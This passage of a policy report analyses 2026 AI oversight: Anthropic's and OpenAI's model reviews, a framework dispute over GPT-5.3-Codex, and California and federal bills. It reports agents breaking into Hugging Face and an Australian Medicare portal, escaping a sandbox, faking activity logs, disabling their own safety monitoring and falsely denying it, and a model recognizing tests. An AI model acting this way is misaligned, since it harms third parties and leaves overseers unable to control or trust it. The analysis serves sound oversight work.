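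The assumptions may well be wrong. A model can consider the possibility of a test without believing it, or believe it and act the same way. Mythos 5 kept attacking after the institute told it the target was real, so whether it thought it was being tested may have made little difference. But the newer Claude models that the institute put through the July scenario attacked less and said more often that they were being tested. Better training could explain both results, but so could better recognition of tests.

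Researchers can try to separate the explanations by suppressing the model's internal signs of suspicion and rerunning the test, as Anthropic did during the February check. They can also study the model's ordinary work, where it has less reason to suspect a test. In September, Anthropic reported that monitoring of an intermediate model, Mythos 5.1, had found certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it covered, and no long-term deception. This evidence is useful but covers only what the monitoring can detect.

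The 3.1% figure therefore supports the "low" rating but does not establish it. The case for adequacy would be stronger if it rested on safeguards that work even if the model has learned to recognize tests, such as strict permissions, secure sandboxes and monitors that can stop an action. A reviewer would need separate evidence that these safeguards work, especially since METR earlier found vulnerabilities in some of Anthropic's internal monitoring.

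### A developer judging its own product

Anthropic designs many of the tests, sets the thresholds, chooses the rating and profits from the release. It acknowledges in its policy that safety work can be at "cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". When it launched Fable 5, it described the cautious safeguards as a way to release the model "both safely and quickly". Commercial pressure can influence even honest executives, because unclear evidence is easy to interpret optimistically.

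Anthropic's judgment about whether a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research can also affect outside scrutiny. In July, the company clarified that a model does not cross this threshold if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. It wants the threshold to mark the point at which AI progress becomes self-reinforcing. The policy's main requirement for outside review applies when a risk report with significant redactions covers a model that has crossed the threshold. By deciding that no model has crossed it, the company also decides that this requirement does not apply. Under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here" in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) is scathing about the company's treatment of the risk from automated AI research.

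Members of Congress have also pressed the company. In a follow-up letter about the summer's incidents, US Representative Greg Casar asked for the rules on when staff must tell the company's leaders about an incident. He also complained that Anthropic had not said whether it would commit to guardrails that guarantee such incidents won't happen again. No developer could honestly give that guarantee with current methods. His question about internal reporting is more practical, since leaders cannot reconsider a decision if nobody tells them what has gone wrong.

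Anthropic's best reply is that it published much of the evidence against its own reviews. It disclosed what the February check had missed, and it reported in its risk report that it had run 133 million chats with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off. A company interested only in its image would have published less. The filter lapse also shows why a review should confirm that safeguards are switched on. According to The Next Web, Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code for the August report and asked it to review the risk assessment. This may catch mistakes, but the review is hardly independent when the model is judging its own safety.

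Outside testers provide a better check. METR reviewed part of the February risk report with access to five passages withheld from the public, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In September, an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic published the incident and rated it as low severity. The UK institute's work changed the understanding of the models even more, because it exposed both the misconduct in July and the extent of test awareness.

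These arrangements have limits. METR (2026), which was not paid, evaluated Mythos 5.2 before its release, using remote access to the model and some information from Anthropic. It found a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. The evaluation concerned research ability, so it did not independently confirm the "low" rating for misalignment. In its policy, Anthropic also promises a third-party review of its compliance about once a year. This review covers only procedure, a weakness it shares with procedural audits in Illinois.

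None of these outsiders can stop a release. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties eventually decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. In June, the company went further and called for governments to be able to block dangerous deployments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

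## OpenAI: a disputed release and incidents in internal use

OpenAI's written procedure requires a review of a model's dangerous abilities and safeguards before release. It requires less before the company's own staff use the model, and very little during training and testing. In February 2026, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking this procedure when it released a coding model. Over the following months, OpenAI's agents broke into outside computer systems, and the best-documented of these incidents happened during testing.

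### Who reviews a model and who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. It defines two levels of ability in each area. A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended networks. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. The framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, far above SB 53's thresholds of fifty casualties or $1 billion.

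Before a deployment, staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses and summarize the results in a capabilities report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of OpenAI, reads the report and decides whether the model has reached a level. If it has, staff write a safeguards report that lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. The group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

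The group can only make recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision and may do so without the group's participation. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A board committee can review decisions and the board can reverse them, but the framework does not require either to approve a deployment. OpenAI promises to record the group's decisions and reasoning, which SB 53 does not require, and employees can ask for a summary.

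It is less certain who does the underlying work. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had split up its preparedness team and given the work to existing teams. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said leaders for each area now reported to the company's head of safety.

The procedure covers agents that OpenAI uses only internally if they are a substantial advance in capability. The safeguards it requires depend on the area and level.

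| Level of ability | For large-scale internal use | For release |
|---|---|---|
| High in biology or chemistry | Security controls | Security controls and safeguards against misuse |
| High in cybersecurity | Security controls and safeguards against a misaligned model | Security controls and safeguards against misuse |
| High in AI self-improvement | Security controls | Security controls |
| Critical in any area | Development stops until OpenAI has specified strong enough safeguards | The same |

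A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the attention to the risk of misalignment during internal use, but noted that only cybersecurity triggers the safeguards. It also objected that OpenAI does not specify how confident it must be that safeguards work. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" leaves as much room for judgment as "adequacy" does in SB 53.

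OpenAI promises to choose a point for reviewing a model still in development only if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

### The release of GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, this was the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

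The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against misalignment that its framework requires for such a model. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it required the safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI had given this reading in the system card. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

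The framework's text mostly supports the Midas Project. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the table's risk column, which explains that a skilled hacking model that can also act alone for long periods might get past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of a High model and does not mention autonomy. OpenAI can reply that a safeguard is pointless without the risk it addresses, and that the table specifies when that risk exists.

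But an appendix weakens that reply. It lists evidence that the model cannot act autonomously as one of several ways to show that safeguards against misalignment are sufficient. On this reading, a lack of autonomy is a way to satisfy the requirement, and OpenAI should have argued the point in a safeguards report. The dispute would then be about the quality of OpenAI's evidence.

That evidence was weak. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and the Midas Project noted that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI also handled uncertainty inconsistently. It assumed that the model was High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence, but did not assume that it was autonomous without a definitive test. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would have applied the safeguards.

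The Midas Project's case also has a weakness, because the group complained about a release, while the table requires these safeguards for large-scale internal use. OpenAI's engineers probably used the new coding model widely, but an outsider would have to prove that.

No authority had taken a public position on the dispute when Nolan reported it. The California attorney general sued OpenAI in November over its testing of advanced models and its claims about safety.

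### When a company interprets its own promise

SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its framework, so a court that took up the complaint would have to decide what the framework means. The law excuses a misleading statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception for breaking a framework. A court that read the table literally could therefore find a violation even if OpenAI honestly believed its own reading, though it might impose a smaller fine. Courts also often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. SB 53 does not specify whether that rule applies to a framework, but the reason for the rule applies here too, because OpenAI could have written a clearer table.

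In practice, the company has the advantage because it interprets the framework first, it holds the evidence about internal use, and only the attorney general can sue. OpenAI's framework also lets the Safety Advisory Group make the final decision when it is unclear whether a model is covered.

OpenAI's interpretation was less credible because OpenAI published it with the model, when it already knew which reading would allow the release. If the explanation changed the framework, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the new version and a justification within thirty days, but a clarification created no further duty. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, saw nothing to clarify, writing that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

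However, strict enforcement can encourage companies to promise less. They write frameworks for models that do not exist yet, so some passages will fit those models badly, and promising less reduces the risk of being fined for bad drafting.

On May 28, OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it describes as its framework under SB 53 and a public summary of its framework under the EU code. The document omits the requirement for safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal use. For risks that arise when a model gets around oversight, it covers released models and, "in some cases", internal ones. OpenAI (2026) described the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

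OpenAI may have split the documents to satisfy several regulators at once, as Anthropic did. But the split would make a complaint like the Midas Project's harder to bring, because OpenAI could argue that SB 53 no longer requires it to keep a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework. An opponent could reply that the new document describes OpenAI's practices as consisting of the two frameworks "together".

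The new document is stricter in other respects. OpenAI promises to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. It also says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. If OpenAI had applied that approach to autonomy in February, GPT-5.3-Codex would have needed the disputed safeguards even on OpenAI's own reading.

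### What the agents did in 2026

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16, most of them from May or June. Six of these, the first published under a new disclosure framework, appeared in mid-September. In one, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient", according to Forlini (2026) in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. OpenAI was also introducing a process for reporting safety problems internally, according to Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*.

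The four cases published on October 16 involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical", but it discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened. OpenAI's rating does not make a case a "critical safety incident" under SB 53.

The model chiefly responsible for the July break-in at Hugging Face was in testing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as a research model that the company never planned to release. It had been in training during the preceding weeks, and in July OpenAI gave it a set of difficult hacking tasks with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for answers elsewhere, running code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtaining limited private data. Agents running another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied some private test data into a public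 dataset. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

The Preparedness Framework probably did not require a full review at this stage, because its main procedure applies to deployments. It does require security controls during the development of any model rated High. OpenAI had treated another model as High in cybersecurity since February, so those controls should have applied if it rated this one the same way. How SB 53 applies depends on whether a large series of tests counts as extensive internal use, which the law leaves open.

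The Frontier Governance Framework contains a more specific promise. Its list of OpenAI's security measures includes running models in sandboxes with outbound connections restricted by default. An agent had gained unintended internet access on May 26, two days before OpenAI published that list. OpenAI did use sandboxes and restrict connections, so it can argue that it kept the promise. But the promise gives the public little protection if a company can keep it with a sandbox that doesn't work.

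In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Whether OpenAI owed a review depends on the agent's stage. OpenAI was training several research models in May and June. If the agent was in training or a test, the answer is the same as for Hugging Face. If staff were using it for ordinary work, the framework required a review if the agent was a substantial advance in capability, but required safeguards against misalignment only if the model was High in cybersecurity and the use was large-scale.

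**Weakened monitoring.** On October 20, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

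The routine instructions suggest ordinary internal use rather than a test. The framework required safeguards against misalignment for a model with High cyber capability in large-scale use, and suggested monitoring as one of them. A review of whether those safeguards were adequate should therefore have considered if an agent could switch the monitoring off.

### Did OpenAI have to tell the state?

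Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan sponsors AB 1, a bill to strengthen SB 53. In *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), her office says it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's text, as reproduced by AGORA, is fairly clear about the Medicare breach but less clear about two other cases.

Three of SB 53's four categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and neither the break-ins nor the weakened monitoring came close to causing any of these. The unauthorized access category covers only a model's weights, so stolen medical records would not qualify.

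That leaves a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face incident meets more of these conditions than state officials' conclusion suggests. The agents got around OpenAI's isolation controls, and an outside investigation found that they had faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI was testing whether the agents could exploit software, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so the exception for tests probably does not apply. OpenAI's own account is useful evidence on catastrophic risk, because the company called the incident a "warning shot" showing that capable agents can take dangerous actions that no human directed. A lawyer for OpenAI could answer that this describes a general trend, while the law requires the particular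 incident to demonstrate a greater chance of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. The law does not specify how large an increase is material.

There was a reasonable case for reporting the incident, and it was stronger at the end of August than on August 10, when Jonathan Snow of the emergency office testified that the incident fell short of the reporting threshold. The fifteen-day deadline runs from the discovery of a critical safety incident. If OpenAI discovered one on July 20, when it connected its agents to the break-in, a report was due by August 4. If the incident was reportable only because of the faked logs, and OpenAI first learned of them on August 26, when it published its findings, the report was due by September 10.

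The monitoring case with the false denial fits some of the wording even better, though it seems to have done far less damage. The agent weakened the monitoring and then lied about it, apparently outside a test. Because the lie came afterwards, OpenAI could argue that it concealed the change but did not help cause it. The state could answer that the lie helped keep the monitoring weak. Increased catastrophic risk would be hard to demonstrate if the agent was merely too eager to finish a task. The other monitoring case is not reportable if that agent did not deceive OpenAI.

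The Medicare breach was probably not reportable under SB 53 unless the agent also deceived OpenAI to escape its controls. Even if it had been, the law would have required a report to California, not Australia. It requires a developer to alert another authority only when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The deadline runs from discovery, so a company that monitors poorly and finds an incident in September has not missed a June deadline.

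Bauer-Kahan's office is therefore right about Hugging Face, but the larger problem is that SB 53 clearly excludes many incidents that officials would want to know about. Whether the public learns of these incidents depends on how the company classifies them. After a press report exposed an incident involving a wiki, OpenAI said it had considered the incident another example of misalignment, like others it had already described in its research. SiliconANGLE contrasts this with the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI handled as a conventional security incident and disclosed the day after it made the connection. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company conceded that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment.

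### Could a review have caught the failures beforehand?

In the Hugging Face case, a review before testing had a better chance of catching the problem than the surprise in July suggests. OpenAI later built a test from the hardest tasks in the same set, adding forbidden targets to see whether a model would attack its surroundings instead of doing its task. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests. Five independent runs at that rate would have had a 98% chance of exposing the problem. By contrast, the concealment that Anthropic missed in its 24-hour check was far too rare for a handful of runs to expose.

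OpenAI knew what to look for only because the incident had already happened, but it had received earlier warnings. One of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission in late May, and the leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not grasp its significance. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed during the break-in. A reviewer who put these facts together might have asked what a persistent model would do when it could not solve a task.

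A reviewer could also have found the weakness without predicting the model's behavior, by asking in advance which safeguards were off, what would contain the model and who would be watching. Hacking tests need reduced safeguards, so other protections have to make up for the missing ones. But OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that before August it did not monitor every training run and test in which models used tools.

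OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident, but this claim deserves some caution because it rests on tests OpenAI ran afterwards. If the claim is correct, OpenAI's internal safeguards against this danger were inadequate and weaker than those on its public products.

Monitoring would still have been necessary. OpenAI's alert came on July 19, eight days after agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. Under the new rules, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within thirty minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert is of the most serious kind, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another thirty minutes that it is a false alarm. The agents took about a day to spread from one part of Hugging Face's systems to several, so a response within an hour could have prevented much of the damage. OpenAI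 estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

The October cases show a limit of this approach, because an agent that can weaken its own monitoring can disable the safeguard meant to catch it. A review before use can partly address this by checking which permissions agents have, but reviewers are much less likely to anticipate that an agent will interpret a routine instruction as permission to change the monitoring. In the Medicare case, a review might have led OpenAI to limit the agent's internet access, but only monitoring could have revealed the breach in June.

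OpenAI's next model, Astra, was the first serious trial of the revised approach. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had already paused some training for two weeks after the break-in, and it delayed its largest planned run until August 28. On September 1, it concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Astra made no attempt on the forbidden targets in the new test. That is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around a known failure, and the next failure may look different.

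These delays were costly and suggest that OpenAI's reviews can affect its decisions. But the framework again left the company to interpret its own promise. It requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified strong enough safeguards, but OpenAI continued some work on Astra under stricter controls. Whether that was allowed depends on when the safeguards became strong enough, which OpenAI judged for itself. OpenAI also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level, but on August 18 it was still promising to revise it.

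In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal deployment and release, with sandboxes for research and alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use. That month, OpenAI began letting outsiders examine its safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors and includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The assessors may notice weaknesses that OpenAI's staff have missed, but SB 53 does not require OpenAI to keep inviting them.

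## Bills of late 2026: assessment duties, embedded evaluators, approval

On December 7, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, a California bill that would put state-assigned evaluators inside the largest AI companies, whether or not the companies invited them. The bill would also create a legal duty to assess a model before internal use, which SB 53 leaves to each company's framework. Other proposals would delay the use of new models in AI research or require government approval before release. As of December 9, none of these proposals had become law.

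### California's steps toward compulsory oversight

In July 2026, California was still debating voluntary audits of AI models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis *SB 813* (2026) that no state law required an independent audit of an AI model. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would create a class of state-approved auditors called independent verification organizations. In the version before the committee, these organizations would judge whether a developer's safeguards were adequate and whether the remaining risk was appropriate given the model's purpose, its foreseeable misuse, the people it affects, and how likely and severe the harm could be. These criteria come closer to defining adequacy than anything in SB 53.

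The legislature approved SB 813 on August 31, MLex (2026) reported, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September. The law is voluntary, as Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. Its main incentive is that if someone later sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the company's liability.

Newsom also signed AB 1405, Bauer-Kahan's law on AI auditors. According to Moses, it creates a compulsory registry, starting in 2029, with rules on independence and reporting. An early version, which the Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed in *AB 1405* (2025), set minimum standards for audits under state statutes. Such standards have little effect on frontier models unless a statute requires an audit, and neither AB 1405 nor SB 813 requires one.

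After the summer's incidents, Newsom moved toward compulsory oversight. In *Executive Order N-9-26*, which he signed on September 18, he gave the state's Government Operations Agency until May 1, 2027 to publish criteria for verification organizations, and until December 1, 2027 to finish the first stage of its work on auditors. He also asked for advice on four changes to the law:

- placing verification organizations inside large developers' laboratories for periodic audits and evaluations
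- having them verify frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include recent losses of control

The agency's recommendations went further than the questions. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on November 18, the agency recommended that the state set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommended that the state have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds its own successors. The agency consulted four outside experts, including the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, a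 former acting director of the White House science office.

SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, included baseline standards and a kill switch. Lost Coast Outpost reported that he has called that veto "the right decision at the time". His change of position is of limited help to the new bills, because he is in his final weeks in office and the legislature cannot take them up until January. His successor will almost certainly decide whether to sign them.

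### What AB 1 would require

AB 1 would make developers assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk "before internal use and release", according to Bauer-Kahan's office. Its summary does not include the word "extensively". If the bill's operative language is equally broad, a trial by ten engineers would trigger the assessment, and companies could no longer postpone it by arguing that a model was not yet in wide use. The summary applies the assessment duty to developers in general, but only large developers would have embedded evaluators.

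The assessment would cover more than SB 53's. Bauer-Kahan wants to lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from fifty deaths or serious injuries to one, Lost Coast Outpost reported. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *RTFB* that the bill treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. A company preparing to use a model for AI research would therefore have to consider whether that research could escape human control, even if it saw no direct route to a death.

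The one-casualty threshold could cause trouble because a single serious injury is much harder to rule out than mass deaths. A company can plausibly argue that its model will not help kill more than fifty people, but not so easily that a system used by millions, or able to act on computer networks, will never contribute to one serious injury. If the bill keeps SB 53's short list of causes, the lower threshold mostly adds smaller versions of the same disasters, such as an attack that shuts down one hospital's equipment. With a looser list, almost every capable model could pose a "catastrophic" risk, and the assessment would be less useful for identifying the most dangerous ones.

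AB 1 would also cover more companies. Mowshowitz puts the new training threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 53's and the same as the European Union's. The test for a large developer would change from $500 million in annual revenue to $100 million in annual spending on frontier AI research and development. Spending is the better measure for internal use, because a company can build and use a powerful model before it sells anything. Suppose a start-up spends $200 million a year on frontier AI research, has almost no sales, and trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. SB 53 does not apply to it, but AB 1 would treat it as a large developer.

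Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a duty to "assess and address" severe threats. Bauer-Kahan's office does not describe an automatic ban on using a model that does badly in its assessment. A company that found a serious danger and did nothing would probably break the duty. A company that added a weak safeguard would have a better defense, but the result would depend on how strictly the state judged the safeguard.

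AB 1 would also let the Governor's Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders, which according to Newsweek could suspend a model's training, use or release. What counts as an emergency is less clear, and it matters more to the review than any other detail of the bill. Bauer-Kahan's office describes the orders as a way to contain a critical safety incident or disclose information about one, which suggests that an incident must already have happened. But Bauer-Kahan told Newsweek that the government would be able to shut models down "if the risks are too high". Under that broader reading, a bad assessment could be enough for the state to act before staff started using the model.

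Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. SB 53 generally allows fifteen days. The definition of a critical safety incident would cover losses of control like those of the summer. That definition would have removed most of the doubt about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in to the state.

### What an embedded evaluator could see and do

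Under AB 1, the state would assign evaluators to provide independent oversight of large developers. In Illinois's audits, by contrast, the company chooses and pays the auditor, and OpenAI can end its embedded assessments. Evaluators under AB 1 would have less reason to soften their findings because the company could not replace them.

Much depends on access, and Bauer-Kahan's office gives no list of the documents, models or meetings that an evaluator could demand. A proposal from Anthropic shows what such a list might contain. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813 quotes the company's June 2026 framework for AI law, under which evaluators would receive:

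- the developer's latest risk report and system cards, without redactions
- access to its most capable models
- reasonable answers to questions about the models, the likelihood of catastrophe, and the safeguards

The evaluator would then publish a review of the report, saying whether it was adequate and rigorous, whether its redactions were appropriate, and whether the evaluator disagreed with its main conclusions.

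This would let an evaluator check the substance of a company's conclusions, which Illinois's auditors may not be able to do. In the earlier example of the model that refused to attack nine practice networks, the evaluator could ask for a version without refusals and rerun the test. But Anthropic's proposal centers on a periodic report. To influence a decision about internal use, an evaluator also needs to know when it will be made and see the evidence beforehand. Working inside the company makes this easier but does not guarantee it. Anthropic's check of Mythos Preview lasted 24 hours, so an evaluator who learned of it the following week could have written about it but not influenced the decision.

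Bauer-Kahan's office also does not give evaluators a veto. Evaluators would probably report to the state, which could then issue an order. This separation is sensible because an evaluator with a veto would have to judge every model correctly within days, while a regulator can ask for a second opinion. But it works only if the evaluator can reach the regulator quickly and the regulator has grounds to act.

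Massachusetts could require outside testing sooner. Mendelsohn (2026) writes in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the state senate passed a provision in July requiring independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The provision is part of an economic development bill, and the house version doesn't include it. Negotiators have had the bill since July 30, and it will lapse if both chambers don't agree by January 5.

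### SB 27: limits on AI research

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would regulate what a company may do with its models even when an assessment finds nothing wrong. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on the same day as AB 1. The most detailed account is *Analyzing SB 27* (2026), by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. They support the bill and disclose that they advised one of its sponsors, but they also list many weaknesses.

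The bill's strictest rules would apply to companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past twelve months and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. From April 1, 2027, such a company would have to wait a set period after last changing a frontier model's weights before using the model for AI research. The bill does not yet specify the length of this period. During the wait, the company could train the model, evaluate it, sell customers access to it and use it for safety and security work.

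This would reverse the usual order, since customers could have a new model before the company's own researchers were allowed to use it for their main work. The concern is that a model used for AI research could help build a more powerful successor. A wait would also give reviewers time they did not have in the February check of Mythos Preview, though under SB 27 the waiting period would end regardless of what they found.

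Suppose the wait is sixty days and the company in the March example finishes its model on March 1. Its researchers could not use the model to speed up AI research until April 30. On April 20, the company discovers that the model has deceived it and retrains it that day to correct the behavior. Changing the weights restarts the wait, so researchers could not use the repaired version for this work until June 19. Read literally, the rule would still let them use the faulty version from April 30, because its weights have not changed. Legislators could avoid this by exempting safety repairs, but companies would then have a reason to describe ordinary improvements as repairs.

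SB 27 would also cap the share of a company's computing power that goes to frontier AI research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill leaves the percentage blank. Because the cap applies to a share, a company could do more research if it also used more computing power for other things. For example, under a 50% cap, a company that uses 70 units for research and 30 to serve customers would have to cut research to 50 units if its total stayed the same. If sales grew until customers used 70 units, it could go back to using 70 for research. The cap would slow a company with few customers much more than one with many. Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee who writes as Roon likes AB 1 but worries about caps of this kind.

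Lifland and colleagues worry most about the exemption for models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Training methods improve so quickly that a new model just under the limit could be better at research than a larger, older one that had completed its wait. A company could also try to count its computing power in whichever way made research look smallest, or leave research to a start-up and use the results.

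Companies would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power and what their models can do. Independent checks of those reports would not start until October 1, 2028, eighteen months after the cap takes effect, and the state would have no power to audit the figures before then. The attorney general could seek a court order and, for each day of each violation, a fine of up to $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The maximum fine for sixteen weeks of forbidden use would therefore be at least $112 million, whereas SB 53 leaves open whether such a period counts as one violation or many.

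From July 2027, the emergency office could also limit the pace of AI progress in other ways or require a minimum share of computing power for safety. Lifland and colleagues think the bill might, "quite optimistically", gain a year or so. Legislators who want a complete stop could instead support a bill for a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, which KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes as part of a package from the same day.

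### The federal proposals

Three proposals in Congress would let a federal regulator block dangerous models. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create the regulator within the Commerce Department and set up a system of evaluations, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ most in when the government gets involved.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Transformer describes approval as a condition of release, so a company would not need it to let its own staff use a model. The government's power to block dangerous models might still apply to an unreleased model, but only if the regulator learned of it.

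The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would come closer to covering internal use. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see models before release. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. As described, this liability could cover an internal model that attacked an outside company during a test, which is roughly what happened to Hugging Face. Liability gives a company a financial reason to review its safeguards even if no official is watching, although the victim has to discover who caused the damage. The draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would begin eighteen months after passage, or around July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027.

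Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. A regulator with the power to block models but no published standard would have to justify each decision separately. The regulator would have flexibility, but companies could not know in advance what evidence would be enough. It is unclear from Transformer's description whether the bill would require evaluations before internal use.

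The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that Trahan released with Representative Jay Obernolte, could undo much of California's work. It would create a federal framework and, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Newsweek reports that it could conflict with some of California's proposals on testing and controlling development.

The word "development" matters a great deal for internal use. A state could argue that the draft leaves in place a requirement to publish a transparency report at release, because that requirement regulates a product on sale. It would be much harder to argue this about SB 27's limits on research, or about an assessment required before engineers use a model to build its successor. The draft could therefore keep California's rules on release but remove those that apply before release, and federal approval under the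 MONITOR Act would not fill that gap.

| Measure | Does it cover internal use? | Status on December 9, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Only if a company volunteers for an audit | Law; criteria due May 2027 |
| AB 1405 | No; it regulates auditors | Law; registry starts in 2029 |
| AB 1 | Yes, through an assessment beforehand | Introduced December 7 |
| SB 27 | Yes, when the use is AI research | Introduced December 7 |
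| Massachusetts provision | Not settled | In negotiation; lapses after January 5 |
| MONITOR Act | Approval applies to release | Proposed; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Probably, through evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Not settled | Proposed; not law |
| Great American AI Act | It could remove state rules on internal use | Discussion draft; not introduced |

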